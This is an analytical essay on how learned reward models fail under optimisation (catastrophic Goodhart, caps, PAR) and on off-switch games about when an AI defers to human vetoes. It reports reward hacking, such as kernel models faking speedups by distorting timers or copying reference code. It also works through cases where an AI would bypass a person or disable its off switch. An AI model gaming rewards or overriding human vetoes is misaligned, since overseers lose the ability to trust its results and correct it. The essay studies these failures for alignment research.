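A designer who writes down a reward function can check that all differences in reward are finite, but a learned reward needs an outside limit to keep them finite. Sensible precautions in data collection can make that limit more important. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues excluded any participant who ever preferred a route that ended by hitting a sheep to one that didn't, because such a choice suggested that the participant had misunderstood the task. Every remaining comparison between such routes therefore favored avoiding the sheep. If people compare total rewards, a larger penalty for hitting a sheep always fits these comparisons better. The true penalty is 50, but the best-fitting estimate is infinite, so the learned penalty keeps growing until training ends.

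The designer of a stated reward also knows its scale. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best unpenalised policy unchanged, but it makes the Bradley–Terry model predict much more consistent votes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore tried 25 scaling factors when they tested how well the true reward predicted people's choices. Scale also matters during training, because the best penalised policy depends on reward divided by t. If raters become more careful and the learned rewards double, the penalty at the same t is half as strong relative to the reward.

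A learned reward, like a stated one, gives every outcome a number, so it can rank any two outcomes even if the people it was learned from could not. In one of the delivery experiments, participants without special instructions answered "Can't Tell" for 27 of 500 pairs, and the researchers discarded those answers before fitting a reward. The fitted reward still ranks those pairs, based on the other votes. Treating the discarded answers as ties would not solve the problem, because being unable to compare two outcomes is different from being indifferent between them.

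Finally, a stated reward applies to extreme outcomes as clearly as to ordinary ones, whereas raters usually compare answers that the starting model produced. Azar and colleagues describe a case with three possible answers in which people compare only the first two. The votes determine the ratio between the probabilities of those two, but any probability for the third fits the votes equally well. IPO's cap does not help, because no comparison involves the third answer. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes a related problem with DPO, whose implied reward is poorly calibrated for answers that the starting model almost never gives, and undefined for answers whose starting probability is zero. Catastrophes and extraordinary successes are likely to be among these answers, so their rewards depend mostly on how the fitted function happens to extend beyond the data.

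## What does optimisation do to large errors in a learned reward?

A learned reward can be badly wrong about a few rare answers and still predict almost every vote. These errors do little harm while the model rarely gives those answers. But training makes answers with high rewards more common, including those whose rewards are high only by mistake. How much the model can gain from such errors depends on how quickly they become rarer as they get larger.

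### The price of an extreme error

An answer's learned reward is U = V + X, where V is its true value and X is the error. Suppose that for answers from the starting model, the error exceeds t with probability 1/t² for every t above 1. The probability of an error above one million is then one in a trillion.

A new policy could give these answers a total probability of 0.001 and make every other answer slightly less likely. If their true values are ordinary, this raises the mean reward by at least 1,000, because each of them has an error above one million. The increase is in fact about 2,000, since errors above one million average two million. The KL divergence from the starting policy is

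0.001 × ln(0.001/10^(−12)) + 0.999 × ln(0.999) ≈ 0.0207 − 0.0010 ≈ 0.02.

Even if the developer multiplied this divergence by 1,000, the penalty would be only 20.

Now suppose that the error exceeds t with probability e^(−t). Errors above 27.6 now have a total probability of one in a trillion. Raising that probability to 0.001 gives the same KL divergence of 0.02, because KL divergence depends only on the probabilities, but it raises the mean reward by only about 0.03.

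With the 1/t² tail, seeking even rarer errors makes the same gain cheaper.

| Errors above | Starting probability | New probability | Increase in mean reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10^(−12) | 10^(−3) | 2,000 | 0.02 |
| 1 billion | 10^(−18) | 10^(−6) | 2,000 | 0.00003 |
| 1 trillion | 10^(−24) | 10^(−9) | 2,000 | 0.00000003 |

With the exponential tail, any policy that raises the mean error by 2,000 has a KL divergence of at least 1,990.

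### Catastrophic Goodhart

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the same thing happens with every heavy-tailed reward. A reward is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than e^(−at) for every positive a. If the starting model's rewards are heavy-tailed and have a finite mean, then for any target and any positive KL budget, some policy within the budget has a mean reward above the target.

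The proof follows the table. Give rewards above t a total probability of c/t, which raises the mean by about c or more. For large t, the KL divergence is at most about

(c/t) × ln(1/P(reward above t)).

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero. The result also applies to language models because they write one token at a time and the reward depends only on the finished text, so suitable probabilities for each token can produce any distribution over texts.

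If the true value is light-tailed (not heavy-tailed), a policy this close to the starting one has almost the same mean true value. Its learned reward can therefore be arbitrarily high while its answers are almost no better on average. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target. The proof doesn't require the error to be independent of the true value.

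They also prove a more hopeful result. If true value and error are independent and light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, then the true value of the best penalised policy grows without limit as the developer weakens the penalty.

The theorem about heavy tails shows that bad policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and think reward and KL divergence would more likely both keep growing. Training learns from the answers it samples, and it would need about a trillion samples to find a one-in-a-trillion error by chance. If a developer samples 100 answers and keeps the one with the largest error, that error averages only about 18 with the 1/t² tail. Training could still reach the extreme errors gradually if more common answers of the same kind also had inflated rewards.

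### Tests on real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 random strings of 1,024 tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts written by a Llama chat model. The rewards looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, except for Starling's rewards for random strings, which were ambiguous.

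Since random sampling rarely reaches the extremes, they also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The best one had a reward of 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the Llama model's own texts. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the Llama model and gain only about 0.02 in mean reward. The search did not cover every sequence, so there may be larger errors that a policy could exploit with less KL divergence. A model with a maximum text length has finitely many possible answers, so its rewards have a maximum and can't strictly be heavy-tailed. The practical question is whether the tail looks heavy up to rewards large enough to dominate training.

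Light-tailed errors can also be harmful. In earlier experiments by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, true quality eventually fell as training pushed a learned reward higher. Kwa and colleagues suspect this happens because error and true value are not independent. In one of their examples, true value follows a standard normal distribution. The reward equals the true value for answers whose true value is below −1 or above 1, and has a normally distributed error with a variance of 4 for the rest. Among answers with a reward above 6, mediocre answers with large positive errors then outnumber excellent ones by more than a million to one. As we select for higher rewards, the average true value approaches but never exceeds 1 (the paper gives a limit of 0).

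El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the tail of the error determines whether pursuing a measure too far is useless or harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show that the result also depends on how the error is related to the true value. In their example, true value averages 1 and is never negative, and large errors are more common for answers with low true values. If errors exceed t with probability 1/t², answers with rewards above 100 have an average true value of about 1/10,000. If the probability is 1/t³, the average is about 1/1,000,000. The lighter tail is worse here because errors that large then occur only at even lower true values.

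### Stronger penalties

A different penalty can strongly discourage exploiting extreme errors. Raising the probability of a rare event from q to p adds about p × ln(p/q) to the KL divergence, but about p²/q to the chi-squared divergence. The chi-squared term is about one million for all three rows of the table above.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, study a family of penalties called Rényi divergences. Order 1 is KL divergence, and order 2 is the logarithm of one plus the chi-squared divergence, or about 13.8 for the same move. They prove that limiting the divergence of any order above 1 also limits the increase in mean reward, if the probability of a reward above t falls at least as fast as e^(−t^a) for some positive a. This covers many heavy tails, but not power laws like 1/t². With that tail the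 error has infinite variance, and limiting the order-2 divergence does not limit the mean reward. However, the possible gain grows extremely slowly with the size of the largest error. At an order-2 divergence of 0.02, a policy can gain about 0.7 from errors up to one million, and about 1.0 from errors up to one trillion.

Zhang and colleagues agree that open reward models usually look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they created heavy tails themselves. They trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters for up to 1,500 steps. The rewards were a small reward model's scores raised to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, with the sign preserved. This keeps the ranking of answers but spreads out the extreme ones. With the 8th power, a score of 2 becomes a reward of 256 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561. A larger reward model that was not used in training scored the results.

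With the KL penalty, this independent score rose and then collapsed, while the training reward generally kept rising. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the independent score rose and levelled off. Zhang and colleagues found a similar difference when they trained a model to exploit a reward model's weaknesses. These results support the theory, but the comparison favours the higher orders. Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises, and they multiplied it by the same factor for every order, so the higher orders were also stronger penalties overall. The independent score also came from another reward model, not from people.

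For agents that act over many steps, *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a chi-squared penalty on how often the agent visits each state, and proves that optimising the learned reward with this penalty improves the true reward. A penalty does not remove the errors in the learned reward, however. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes this objection to KL penalties, calls them a last-resort hedge, and notes that some recent large training runs don't use them.

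### Capping and squashing the reward

Developers can also limit the reward itself. A hard cap replaces every reward above some level with that level, while a squashing function flattens out gradually. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, a policy with a KL divergence of 0.02 from the base policy can raise the mean reward by at most 0.1, however heavy the tail of the original reward was.

The limit has to apply to each answer separately. Kwa and colleagues consider a developer who instead squashes the mean reward into a bounded range. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can bring the squashed mean close to its ceiling with a few extreme errors and almost no KL divergence. Better answers then add almost nothing to the squashed mean, so the best policies under this objective have about the same true value as the starting model.

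*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of limiting rewards. Its proposed method, Preference as Reward (PAR), takes a reference answer from the starting model and rewards each new answer with the Bradley–Terry probability that it beats the reference. Raising the new answer's lead in learned reward from 0 to 1 adds 0.23 to the training reward, but raising it from 5 to 10 adds only 0.007.

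They trained Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, on about 33,000 examples using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, then compared the trained model's answers with those of the starting model on the AlpacaEval benchmark, with an adjustment for length. It also graded conversations from 0 to 10 on another benchmark, MT-Bench.

| Reward used in training | AlpacaEval win rate | Average answer length | MT-Bench score |
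|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50% | 899 | 4.56 |
| Original learned reward | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation from the running mean | 0% | 3,096 | 1.26 |
| Rescaled using the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 |

Training on the original reward ruined the model. When one user asked for an introductory slide on microchips in aerospace, it replied with a meaningless string of technical and poetic words. Clipping did no better, possibly because its limits depend on the running mean and so rise as the model finds answers with higher rewards. In a separate test, fixed ceilings reduced the damage, and so did raising the KL penalty's coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1. The runs in the table used a coefficient of only 0.005, so a stronger penalty might have narrowed the gap between the original reward and PAR. During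 a second pass through the training data, win rates fell with the rescaled reward but stayed high with PAR.

Fu and colleagues did not test whether the errors were heavy-tailed, and PAR may have helped for another reason. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict future rewards, and very large rewards make this harder. PAR's benefits were smaller with GRPO, an algorithm that has no critic. When they used GRPO to train Llama 3.1 8B, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with the original reward and to about 62% with PAR. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the final win rate was slightly higher with the original reward (84%) than with PAR (81%). GPT-5-nano, another language model, judged these later runs. As a check, two of the paper's authors judged 200 comparisons from one PPO run with PAR, and they preferred the trained model about as often as GPT-5-nano did. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that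 PAR does little to improve the best model that training produces. Its main advantage is that the model stays good for longer, which makes it easier to stop training before the model gets worse.

### Errors below the cap

A cap has no effect on errors smaller than itself. Fu and colleagues found that the reward model's predicted win rates matched DeepSeek-V3's judgements reasonably well up to about 80% and were less reliable above that. A predicted win rate of 80% corresponds to a reward lead of only 1.4. PAR still gives up to 0.2 more reward for a larger lead, so it weakens the incentive to exploit errors in this range but does not remove it.

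Projects that train language models to write GPU kernels, the small programs that do calculations on graphics chips, show this more concretely because their developers can measure speed directly. *AMDKernelVault* (2026) gives 0.4 for a kernel that compiles, another 1.0 for correct results, and a bonus for running s times as fast as the reference program:

0.375 × (log₂ s)², up to a maximum of 1.5.

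A kernel that is twice as fast earns a bonus of 0.375, and one that is four times as fast earns the full 1.5.

*CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a median speedup of 1.42 on 250 kernels, an average of 3.12 and a maximum of 120. It also reports that the model could distort the timing by running work on additional streams, which are separate queues of instructions. This produced a reported speedup of 18 without making the calculation any faster. Under AMDKernelVault's formula, the fake speedup would earn the full bonus of 1.5, while a genuine speedup of 1.42 would earn about 0.1. The cap would stop a fake millionfold speedup from dominating training, but a fake fourfold speedup would already earn the maximum reward.

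Some exploits don't need an unusually high reward. According to *Kevin* (2025), a small model that often failed to write working kernels learned to copy the reference program. The copies were probably the only answers with a positive reward, so training reinforced them strongly. Lowering a cap on the reward would not have distinguished them from honest work. The researchers switched to a more capable model and later gave a reward of zero to any answer that used the reference program's ready-made operations.

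### Lost distinctions and where to put the cap

A lower cap excludes more errors but also hides more real differences. Li and colleagues' model made one kernel 64 times as fast by replacing a full matrix multiplication with a much simpler calculation. The formula in *AMDKernelVault* would reward this discovery no more than it rewards a fourfold speedup. *AMDKernelVault* reports that the exact cap makes little difference to its results, because typical speedups during training are well below it. That is reassuring about ordinary kernels, but a cap still undervalues rare discoveries like the 64-fold speedup.

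Sometimes the task suggests a cap. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) measures kernels against the fastest speed the hardware allows, so a faster measurement must be an error. A cap at that speed would not exclude any genuine achievement. It would still miss fake speedups below the limit, so the benchmark also checks for work hidden from the timer and for tampering with the timing functions. Written answers have no comparable physical limit, so a developer has to choose the cap by judgement or by seeing which one gives good results.

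### When the true value is heavy-tailed

A cap also causes problems if very high or very low rewards are sometimes correct. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose returns are heavy-tailed. Suppose a trade gains 1 with probability 99% and loses 1,000 with probability 1%, so it loses 9.01 on average. If the developer clips rewards to between −1 and 1, the average becomes a gain of 0.98, and the agent makes the trade. Clipping doesn't change the rewards for ordinary trades, but it removes nearly all of the loss that makes this trade a mistake.

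If the true value is heavy-tailed, the theorem no longer predicts what happens to it. Kwa and colleagues say in *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a post about their result, that they can't guarantee anything in this case. A policy could then greatly increase the true value with very little KL divergence, just as it could increase the error.

If true value and error are independent and both heavy-tailed, a very high reward usually comes from one of them alone. Suppose the true value exceeds t with probability 1/t² and the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³. A reward above 1,000 is then about a thousand times as likely to come from a high true value as from a large error, so capping the reward would mostly discard successes. Swapping the two distributions reverses these odds, and a cap would then mostly discard mistakes.

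The sum U = V + X has the same distribution in both cases, so measuring the tail of a learned reward, as Kwa and colleagues did, can't show whether a cap would help or harm. The developer needs separate evidence about the true value of some answers with very high rewards. A more reliable timer can provide that evidence for a kernel. But there may be no way to check a claim that a plan will benefit a trillion people before acting on it, and a cap low enough to make the happy-life planner ignore false claims of this kind would also make it ignore true ones.

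## Should an AI that is unsure of the utility function still defer to people?

A cap on rewards limits every very high reward, including the correct ones. A developer could instead have the AI treat its estimate of the utility function as uncertain and let a person veto its plans. An AI that maximises expected utility has a good reason to accept a veto from someone who never makes mistakes, but if the person sometimes makes mistakes, unbounded utilities can remove that reason.

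### The assistance game

The standard model comes from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*. It is a simple assistance game, in which an AI tries to maximise a person's utility without knowing exactly what that utility is. The AI has a plan whose utility for the person is U, and it has three options:

- Act. The AI carries out the plan without asking, for example after disabling its off switch. The person gets U.
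- Switch itself off. The person gets 0.
- Defer. The AI proposes the plan and waits. The person gets U if they allow the plan, and 0 if they switch the AI off.

The person knows U, but the AI has only a probability distribution over it. A rational person allows the plan when U is positive and vetoes it when U is negative, so deferring yields whichever is larger, U or 0. This is never less than U and never less than 0, so its average can't be lower than the average of either:

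E[max(U, 0)] ≥ E[U] and E[max(U, 0)] ≥ 0.

Suppose the AI thinks its plan has a 90% chance of being worth 10 and a 10% chance of being worth −20. Acting has an expected utility of 9 − 2 = 7. Deferring has an expected utility of 9, because the person vetoes the plan if it is bad. The AI should therefore defer, even though it is fairly confident the plan is good.

The gain from deferring rather than acting is the average loss that the veto prevents, E[max(−U, 0)], which is 2 here. The gain from deferring rather than switching off is E[max(U, 0)], which is 9. The AI's incentive to defer is the smaller of these gains. If the AI is certain whether the plan is good or bad, it has nothing to learn from the person and its incentive to defer is zero.

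Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with a theorem that free information never lowers an agent's expected utility. The veto is informative only because it depends on U. If the off switch were pressed at random, waiting would never beat the better of the other two options.

### People who make mistakes

If the person in the example makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring is worth 9 − 11e. Once e exceeds 18%, this is less than the 7 from acting without asking, so the AI should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool.

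They also consider a person who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The person allows the plan with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where e is now the base of natural logarithms and a larger β means more mistakes. This is the Bradley–Terry curve again. If the AI's belief about U is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain from deferring is

σ² × (average slope of the curve) − |μ| × (probability that the person overrules the AI's best guess).

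With μ = 1 and β = 1, deferring loses about 0.13 if σ is 1 but gains about 0.60 if σ is 3, so more uncertainty makes the AI more willing to defer. However, a designer can't simply maximize the AI's uncertainty, because in simulations, an AI that was more uncertain than its evidence justified produced less value, and the loss was greater when it had more plans to choose from.

In this model, the person's decision is also the AI's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that an AI with another source might disable the switch, learn more, and then decide for itself.

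### Learning the utility function from choices

The original off-switch game doesn't explain where the AI's uncertainty comes from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the game to arbitrary beliefs and kinds of irrationality, and shows that the AI's choice depends on only five statistics. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon object in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) that this version models an irrational person as someone who minimises their own utility, and that its AI never learns the person's preferences.

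They recast the problem as a signalling game, in which a player with private information sends a message to one without it:

1. The person has a utility function over possible acts. In one of their examples, the acts are to refund a customer immediately, refuse a refund, or ask the customer to send the product back for inspection.
2. The person's message is a set of choices between such acts, possibly with some mistakes.
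3. From these choices, the AI learns a probability distribution over utility functions. It uses a Gaussian process, which gives a normally distributed estimate for each act and shows how uncertain that estimate is.
4. The AI compares a new act with the status quo. It can carry out the new act, do nothing, or let the person decide.

They prove the following results, which they first presented in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025).

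| | AI is certain of the utilities | AI is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Person never errs | Deferring ties with the best alternative | Deferring is always optimal |
| Person sometimes errs | Deferring is never optimal | Depends on the size of the errors and the uncertainty |

The left-hand column also applies to an AI that is certain but wrong. An AI that treats a single estimated score as the truth therefore has no reason to let an error-prone person overrule it, however poor the estimate is. Many reward models output only a single score.

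Benavoli and colleagues tested this with 1,000 simulated people, each of whom made 30 noisy comparisons. An AI that used only its single best estimate never deferred. Three other versions approximated the uncertainty in different ways. They all sometimes deferred, and they made similar decisions. So a rough estimate of uncertainty may be enough.

An AI has less incentive to defer when asking a person lowers utility. If asking lowers it by any amount, an AI that is certain of the utilities never defers, even to a person who makes no mistakes. In the example with an expected gain of 2, the AI would stop asking once a question lowered utility by more than 2.

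### People who can't rank their options

These results assume that the person has a single utility function. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that one utility function can't represent values that people are unable or unwilling to trade off against each other, and that reward learning is suitable only for narrow tasks in which people are willing to make such trade-offs.

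Benavoli and colleagues show how forcing people to choose can mislead the AI. Suppose someone scores a new job at 8 for pay and 2 for free time, and their current job at 3 and 6. If forced to choose, they take a weighted average of each job's scores. They choose the new job if pay gets more than 4/9 of the weight, and the current job if it gets less. If the weight varies a little from day to day, their answers will vary too. The AI will interpret the variation as error, although the person has made no mistake. If the AI is also certain of the utilities it has learned, it will never defer.

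They remedy this by letting people answer that two options are incomparable and having the AI learn several utility functions. One option then dominates another only if it is better according to all of them. They assume that the person keeps the status quo unless the new option dominates it, and state that deferring to a rational person is then never dominated.

This last claim does not seem to hold in general. Suppose the AI thinks a different job is equally likely to add 10 to the score for pay and subtract 1 from the score for free time, or to do the reverse. The person knows which is true, but can't rank the jobs in either case and so keeps the current one. Deferring changes nothing, whereas acting raises both scores by 4.5 on average, so acting dominates deferring. The same can happen with the normal distributions that Benavoli and colleagues use. If the improvements on the two scores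 are independent, each with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, acting raises each score by 1 on average, and deferring by only about 0.91.

Their proof applies the argument for one utility function to each function separately. That would work if the person always got the option that is better under every function, but someone who keeps the status quo when options are incomparable does not always get it. Russell's case of the hike and the show has the same structure, because an option can look better before the coin lands without being better given either result.

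### Infinite expectations

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate their theorem with normal distributions, and Benavoli and colleagues use them in their proofs, so these expectations are all finite. Neither paper covers the case where the AI's uncertainty has a heavy upper tail. The argument below extends theirs to that case and is not a result from either paper.

Suppose the plan has a 1/2 chance of being worth −10, and otherwise its utility is a St. Petersburg prize. Acting has infinite expected utility, because the possible loss subtracts only 5 from an infinite sum. Deferring to a rational person also has infinite expected utility, so comparing the two totals doesn't show which is better. But the person's veto changes the outcome only if the plan is worth −10, in which case it prevents a loss of 10. The expected difference is therefore 5 in favour of deferring.

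In general, the expected advantage of deferring over acting is E[max(−U, 0)], which depends only on the lower tail of U, so it is finite whenever the average loss is finite, however heavy the upper tail is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues first define the incentive to defer as the expected utility of deferring minus that of the best alternative, which in this example is ∞ − ∞. They then rewrite it as the smaller of the expected gains from deferring over each alternative. These gains are 5 and ∞ here, so the incentive is 5.

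If the lower tail is also heavy enough to make the average loss infinite, the expected advantage of deferring becomes infinite, and the AI can't use it to decide how much to give up for the person's advice. Deferring is still better, because a rational veto never makes the result worse. Deferring also stochastically dominates acting whenever the plan might be bad, so it is also better under a decision theory like Goodsell's, which allows unbounded utilities.

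The argument breaks down if the person makes mistakes at a constant rate. Suppose they wrongly veto good plans with probability e, however good the plans are. Their vetoes of bad plans save at most 5 on average, but their mistakes cost

e × 1/2 × (1 + 1 + 1 + …),

which is infinite for any e above zero. The AI should therefore bypass someone who makes one mistake in a billion decisions. If both tails are heavy, the expected gains and losses from deferring are both infinite, and comparing expected differences gives no answer either.

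Capping utility removes the infinity, and the cap can be very high. If the person misjudges 10% of both good and bad plans, deferring remains better until the largest prize exceeds 2^90, or about 10^27. Prizes that grow faster relative to their probabilities, like those in de Blanc's proofs, would reverse the decision much sooner.

The problem also disappears if mistakes become rare quickly enough as the stakes rise. With the curve that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use, wrong vetoes reduce expected utility by at most 0.28β, whatever the upper tail looks like. It is doubtful that real people behave like this. In Xing's model of limited attention, people can choose almost at random even when the difference between two options is very important.

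### Comparing utility functions on different scales

An AI can also be unsure whether the person's utility has a cap. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.99 to a utility function that ranges from 0 to 1, and 0.01 to one without a cap. An act would lose 1 on the first function and gain 1,000 on the second. Its expected utility is

0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × 1,000 = 9.01.

The AI is 99% sure that the act replaces the best possible outcome with the worst, but it still prefers acting to doing nothing. Deferring to a person who never errs is worth 10, so the AI should ask such a person. But if the person errs more than 9% of the time, the AI should act without asking. If the possible gain is a million, an error rate of one in 10,000 is enough for the AI to act without asking.

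These results depend on an arbitrary choice of units. Dividing the second function by 1,000 doesn't change the preferences it represents, but it lowers the act's expected utility to −0.98. Simple choices between acts reveal even less about the utility function. Benavoli and colleagues point out that their AI can learn a utility function from such choices only up to a transformation that preserves the ranking.

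If the person never errs and asking has no downside, the right decision depends only on whether U is positive, so the units don't matter. Otherwise, the AI needs a common scale for the utility functions it considers possible. Philosophers face the same problem when they ask how to act when unsure which moral theory is true, since different theories may measure value in different units.

Ted Lockhart proposed scaling every theory so that its best and worst available options are equally far apart. With only two options, acting and doing nothing, the gap between them becomes 1 on both utility functions, and the AI does nothing. But the result depends on which options are available. If we add a third option worth a million on the second function, the original gain of 1,000 on that function shrinks to 0.001.

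We could avoid this by using the range over all possible outcomes, but a function without a cap has an infinite range. Dividing by infinity would reduce every finite difference to zero. The AI would then ignore the uncapped function, even if it were 99% sure this function was correct.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord have defended giving every theory the same variance instead, by dividing each utility function by its standard deviation across the options. Suppose there are 100 equally weighted options. One function gives half of them a utility of 0 and half a utility of 1. A second function gives one option 1,000 and the rest 0.

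| | Half the options at 1, half at 0 | One option at 1,000, the rest at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap after equalising ranges | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 0.5 | 99.5 |
| Gap after equalising variances | 2 | 10.05 |

Equalising variances gives more influence to a function that distinguishes only one rare option from the rest. With 40,000 options, the utility gap between that option and the rest would be 200, so a 1% probability of this function would outweigh a 99% probability of the other function.

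An uncapped function can also have a finite variance. If outcomes with utilities 1, 2, 3 and so on have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the variance is 2. Equalising variances then reduces a gain of 1,000 to about 707, which is still worth 7.07 at a probability of 0.01. The loss on the other function is worth at most 1.98, so the AI still acts. With a finite variance, a large enough prize will always dominate the decision, and equalising variances only changes how large it has to be. If the outcomes had utilities 2, 4, 8 and so on with the same weights, the variance would be infinite, and the uncapped function would again lose all influence.

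Both methods assume that each utility function should have equal influence before the AI weights it by its probability. Equalising ranges measures influence by the gap between the highest and lowest utilities, and equalising variances measures it by how much the options' utilities typically differ. Equal influence is easier to defend for rival moral theories than for guesses about one person, because one guess may be that the person cares far more about some outcome than the other guesses imply.

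For one person, a designer can instead use the reference points of the standard gamble, assigning a utility of 0 to no benefit and 1 to some modest benefit under every hypothesis. But this gives the uncapped function its full influence again. It also assumes the modest benefit matters equally under every hypothesis. A different reference point could reverse the decision, as changing from dollars to euros changed the inferred probabilities of calm and turbulent years.

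Benavoli and colleagues fix the scale through the Gaussian process, which sets how widely utilities vary before the AI has seen any choices. This resembles equalising variances. The normal distribution also makes enormous utilities extremely improbable, so the AI starts by largely assuming that the person doesn't have them.

### When the person and the AI know different things

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption, made so far, that the person knows everything relevant about the plan. In its main example, an AI helps someone delete files. The person knows whether their operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the AI knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

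| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always defers, the person allows the code only on version 2.0, where the code's average value is 2 rather than −1, and the expected payoff is 1. If the AI instead runs legacy code without asking and defers only about modern code, the expected payoff rises to 1.75, which is the best they can do without further communication. The AI should therefore sometimes bypass the person, even though they both want the same thing and the person is perfectly rational.

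Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always defer without loss if the person's observations include everything useful in its own. If the AI's observations include everything useful in the person's, it never needs to defer. Between these extremes, giving the person more information, giving the AI less, or allowing limited communication can make the AI defer less often. But if the AI can tell the person everything it has observed, it can again always defer without loss. In the example, the AI would only have to say which kind of code it has, and the expected payoff would rise to 2.

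*Human Control* (2023) includes a similar requirement among its conditions for an assistance agent to accept shutdown. The agent must know what the person has observed, as well as what they value.

Benavoli and colleagues accept that Garber and colleagues' result undermines their own guarantees, but they attribute the problem to letting the AI form its own beliefs and infer only the person's tastes. Their AI instead learns the person's preferences between acts, which reflect both beliefs and tastes. They conclude that the person and the AI need separate utilities for acts, and leave the resulting game between the two to future work.

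This reply explains why the two may disagree, but it doesn't solve the file-deletion problem. An AI that adopted the person's preferences between acts would run the code on version 2.0 and not on version 1.0. Its expected payoff would again be 1, because it would ignore what it knows about the code.

With unbounded utilities, an AI may refuse to defer even to someone who knows everything it knows and more. Suppose the AI is in the position of Lin, the ticket owner in Russell and Isaacs's story. Its current plan corresponds to ticket A, and a possible new plan corresponds to ticket B plus $50. The person shares the AI's preferences and also knows how the new plan will turn out.

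Like Lin, the AI prefers to switch. But the person, like Lin's well-informed friend, will favour the current plan whatever they know, so they will veto the switch. The AI can predict this, so it will switch without asking. Garber and colleagues' theorem does not cover this case because it assumes finitely many states.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two general reasons why an AI might not defer. It might not value learning, and even if it does, it might not be certain to learn people's actual preferences. An AI in Lin's position illustrates the first reason, since it would give something up to keep the better-informed person from deciding.

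## Can one goal be given infinite priority over another?

An AI in Lin's position bypasses the better-informed person because it trades deference off against its other goals when maximizing expected utility. A designer could instead rank obedience above all those goals, so that no gain on them could make up for ignoring a shutdown command. Such a ranking violates continuity (the Archimedean axiom) but is consistent with the other three von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

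### Expected utility without the Archimedean axiom

An agent that satisfies Completeness, Transitivity and Independence but not Continuity still maximises expected utility, but each outcome has a list of utilities instead of one. The agent averages each utility separately and compares options by these averages in order, until it reaches one that differs. Melvin Hausner worked this out in the early 1950s, and *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) explains the result.

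Suppose the first utility is 1 if an AI obeys and 0 if it doesn't, and the second is the amount of work it does. Certain obedience with 10 units of work beats certain obedience with 2 units. Both beat a 99.9% chance of obedience with 1,000 units.

No utility function can represent this ranking. For every chance of obedience, it would have to give different utilities to 2 and 10 units of work, leaving a gap between them. These gaps could not overlap, because a higher chance of obedience is always preferred, whatever the amount of work. Each gap would therefore contain a fraction that no other gap contains. This is impossible, because there are more possible chances between 0 and 1 than there are fractions.

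We can change the scale or zero point of an ordinary utility function without changing the preferences it represents. With a list of utilities in priority order, we can also add any multiple of an earlier utility to a later one. For example, adding a million times the obedience score to the work score changes nothing, because the AI considers work only when obedience is tied. The two scores have no exchange rate, so the designer does not need the common scale that caused trouble when an AI was unsure which utility function was correct.

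Shakerinava and colleagues state the theorem for finite lists, which are always enough if there are finitely many outcomes. If there are infinitely many, the list may have to be infinite. For example, an agent could number the outcomes, maximise the chance of outcome 1, break ties by the chance of outcome 2, then by the chance of outcome 3, and so on.

### Infinite priority and countable dominance

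Maggie's preferences showed that infinite priority is compatible with Countable Independence, which covers infinite mixtures. *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries* (Russell, 2020) proves the general result that complete and transitive preferences satisfy Countable Independence exactly when a list of bounded utilities represents them.

To see why such a list is sufficient, we can replace some components of an infinite mixture with better ones and leave the rest as good as before. No replacement lowers the first utility on the list that any of them changes, and at least one raises it. Since this utility is bounded, the weighted sum of the changes is a finite positive number, so the mixture has improved.

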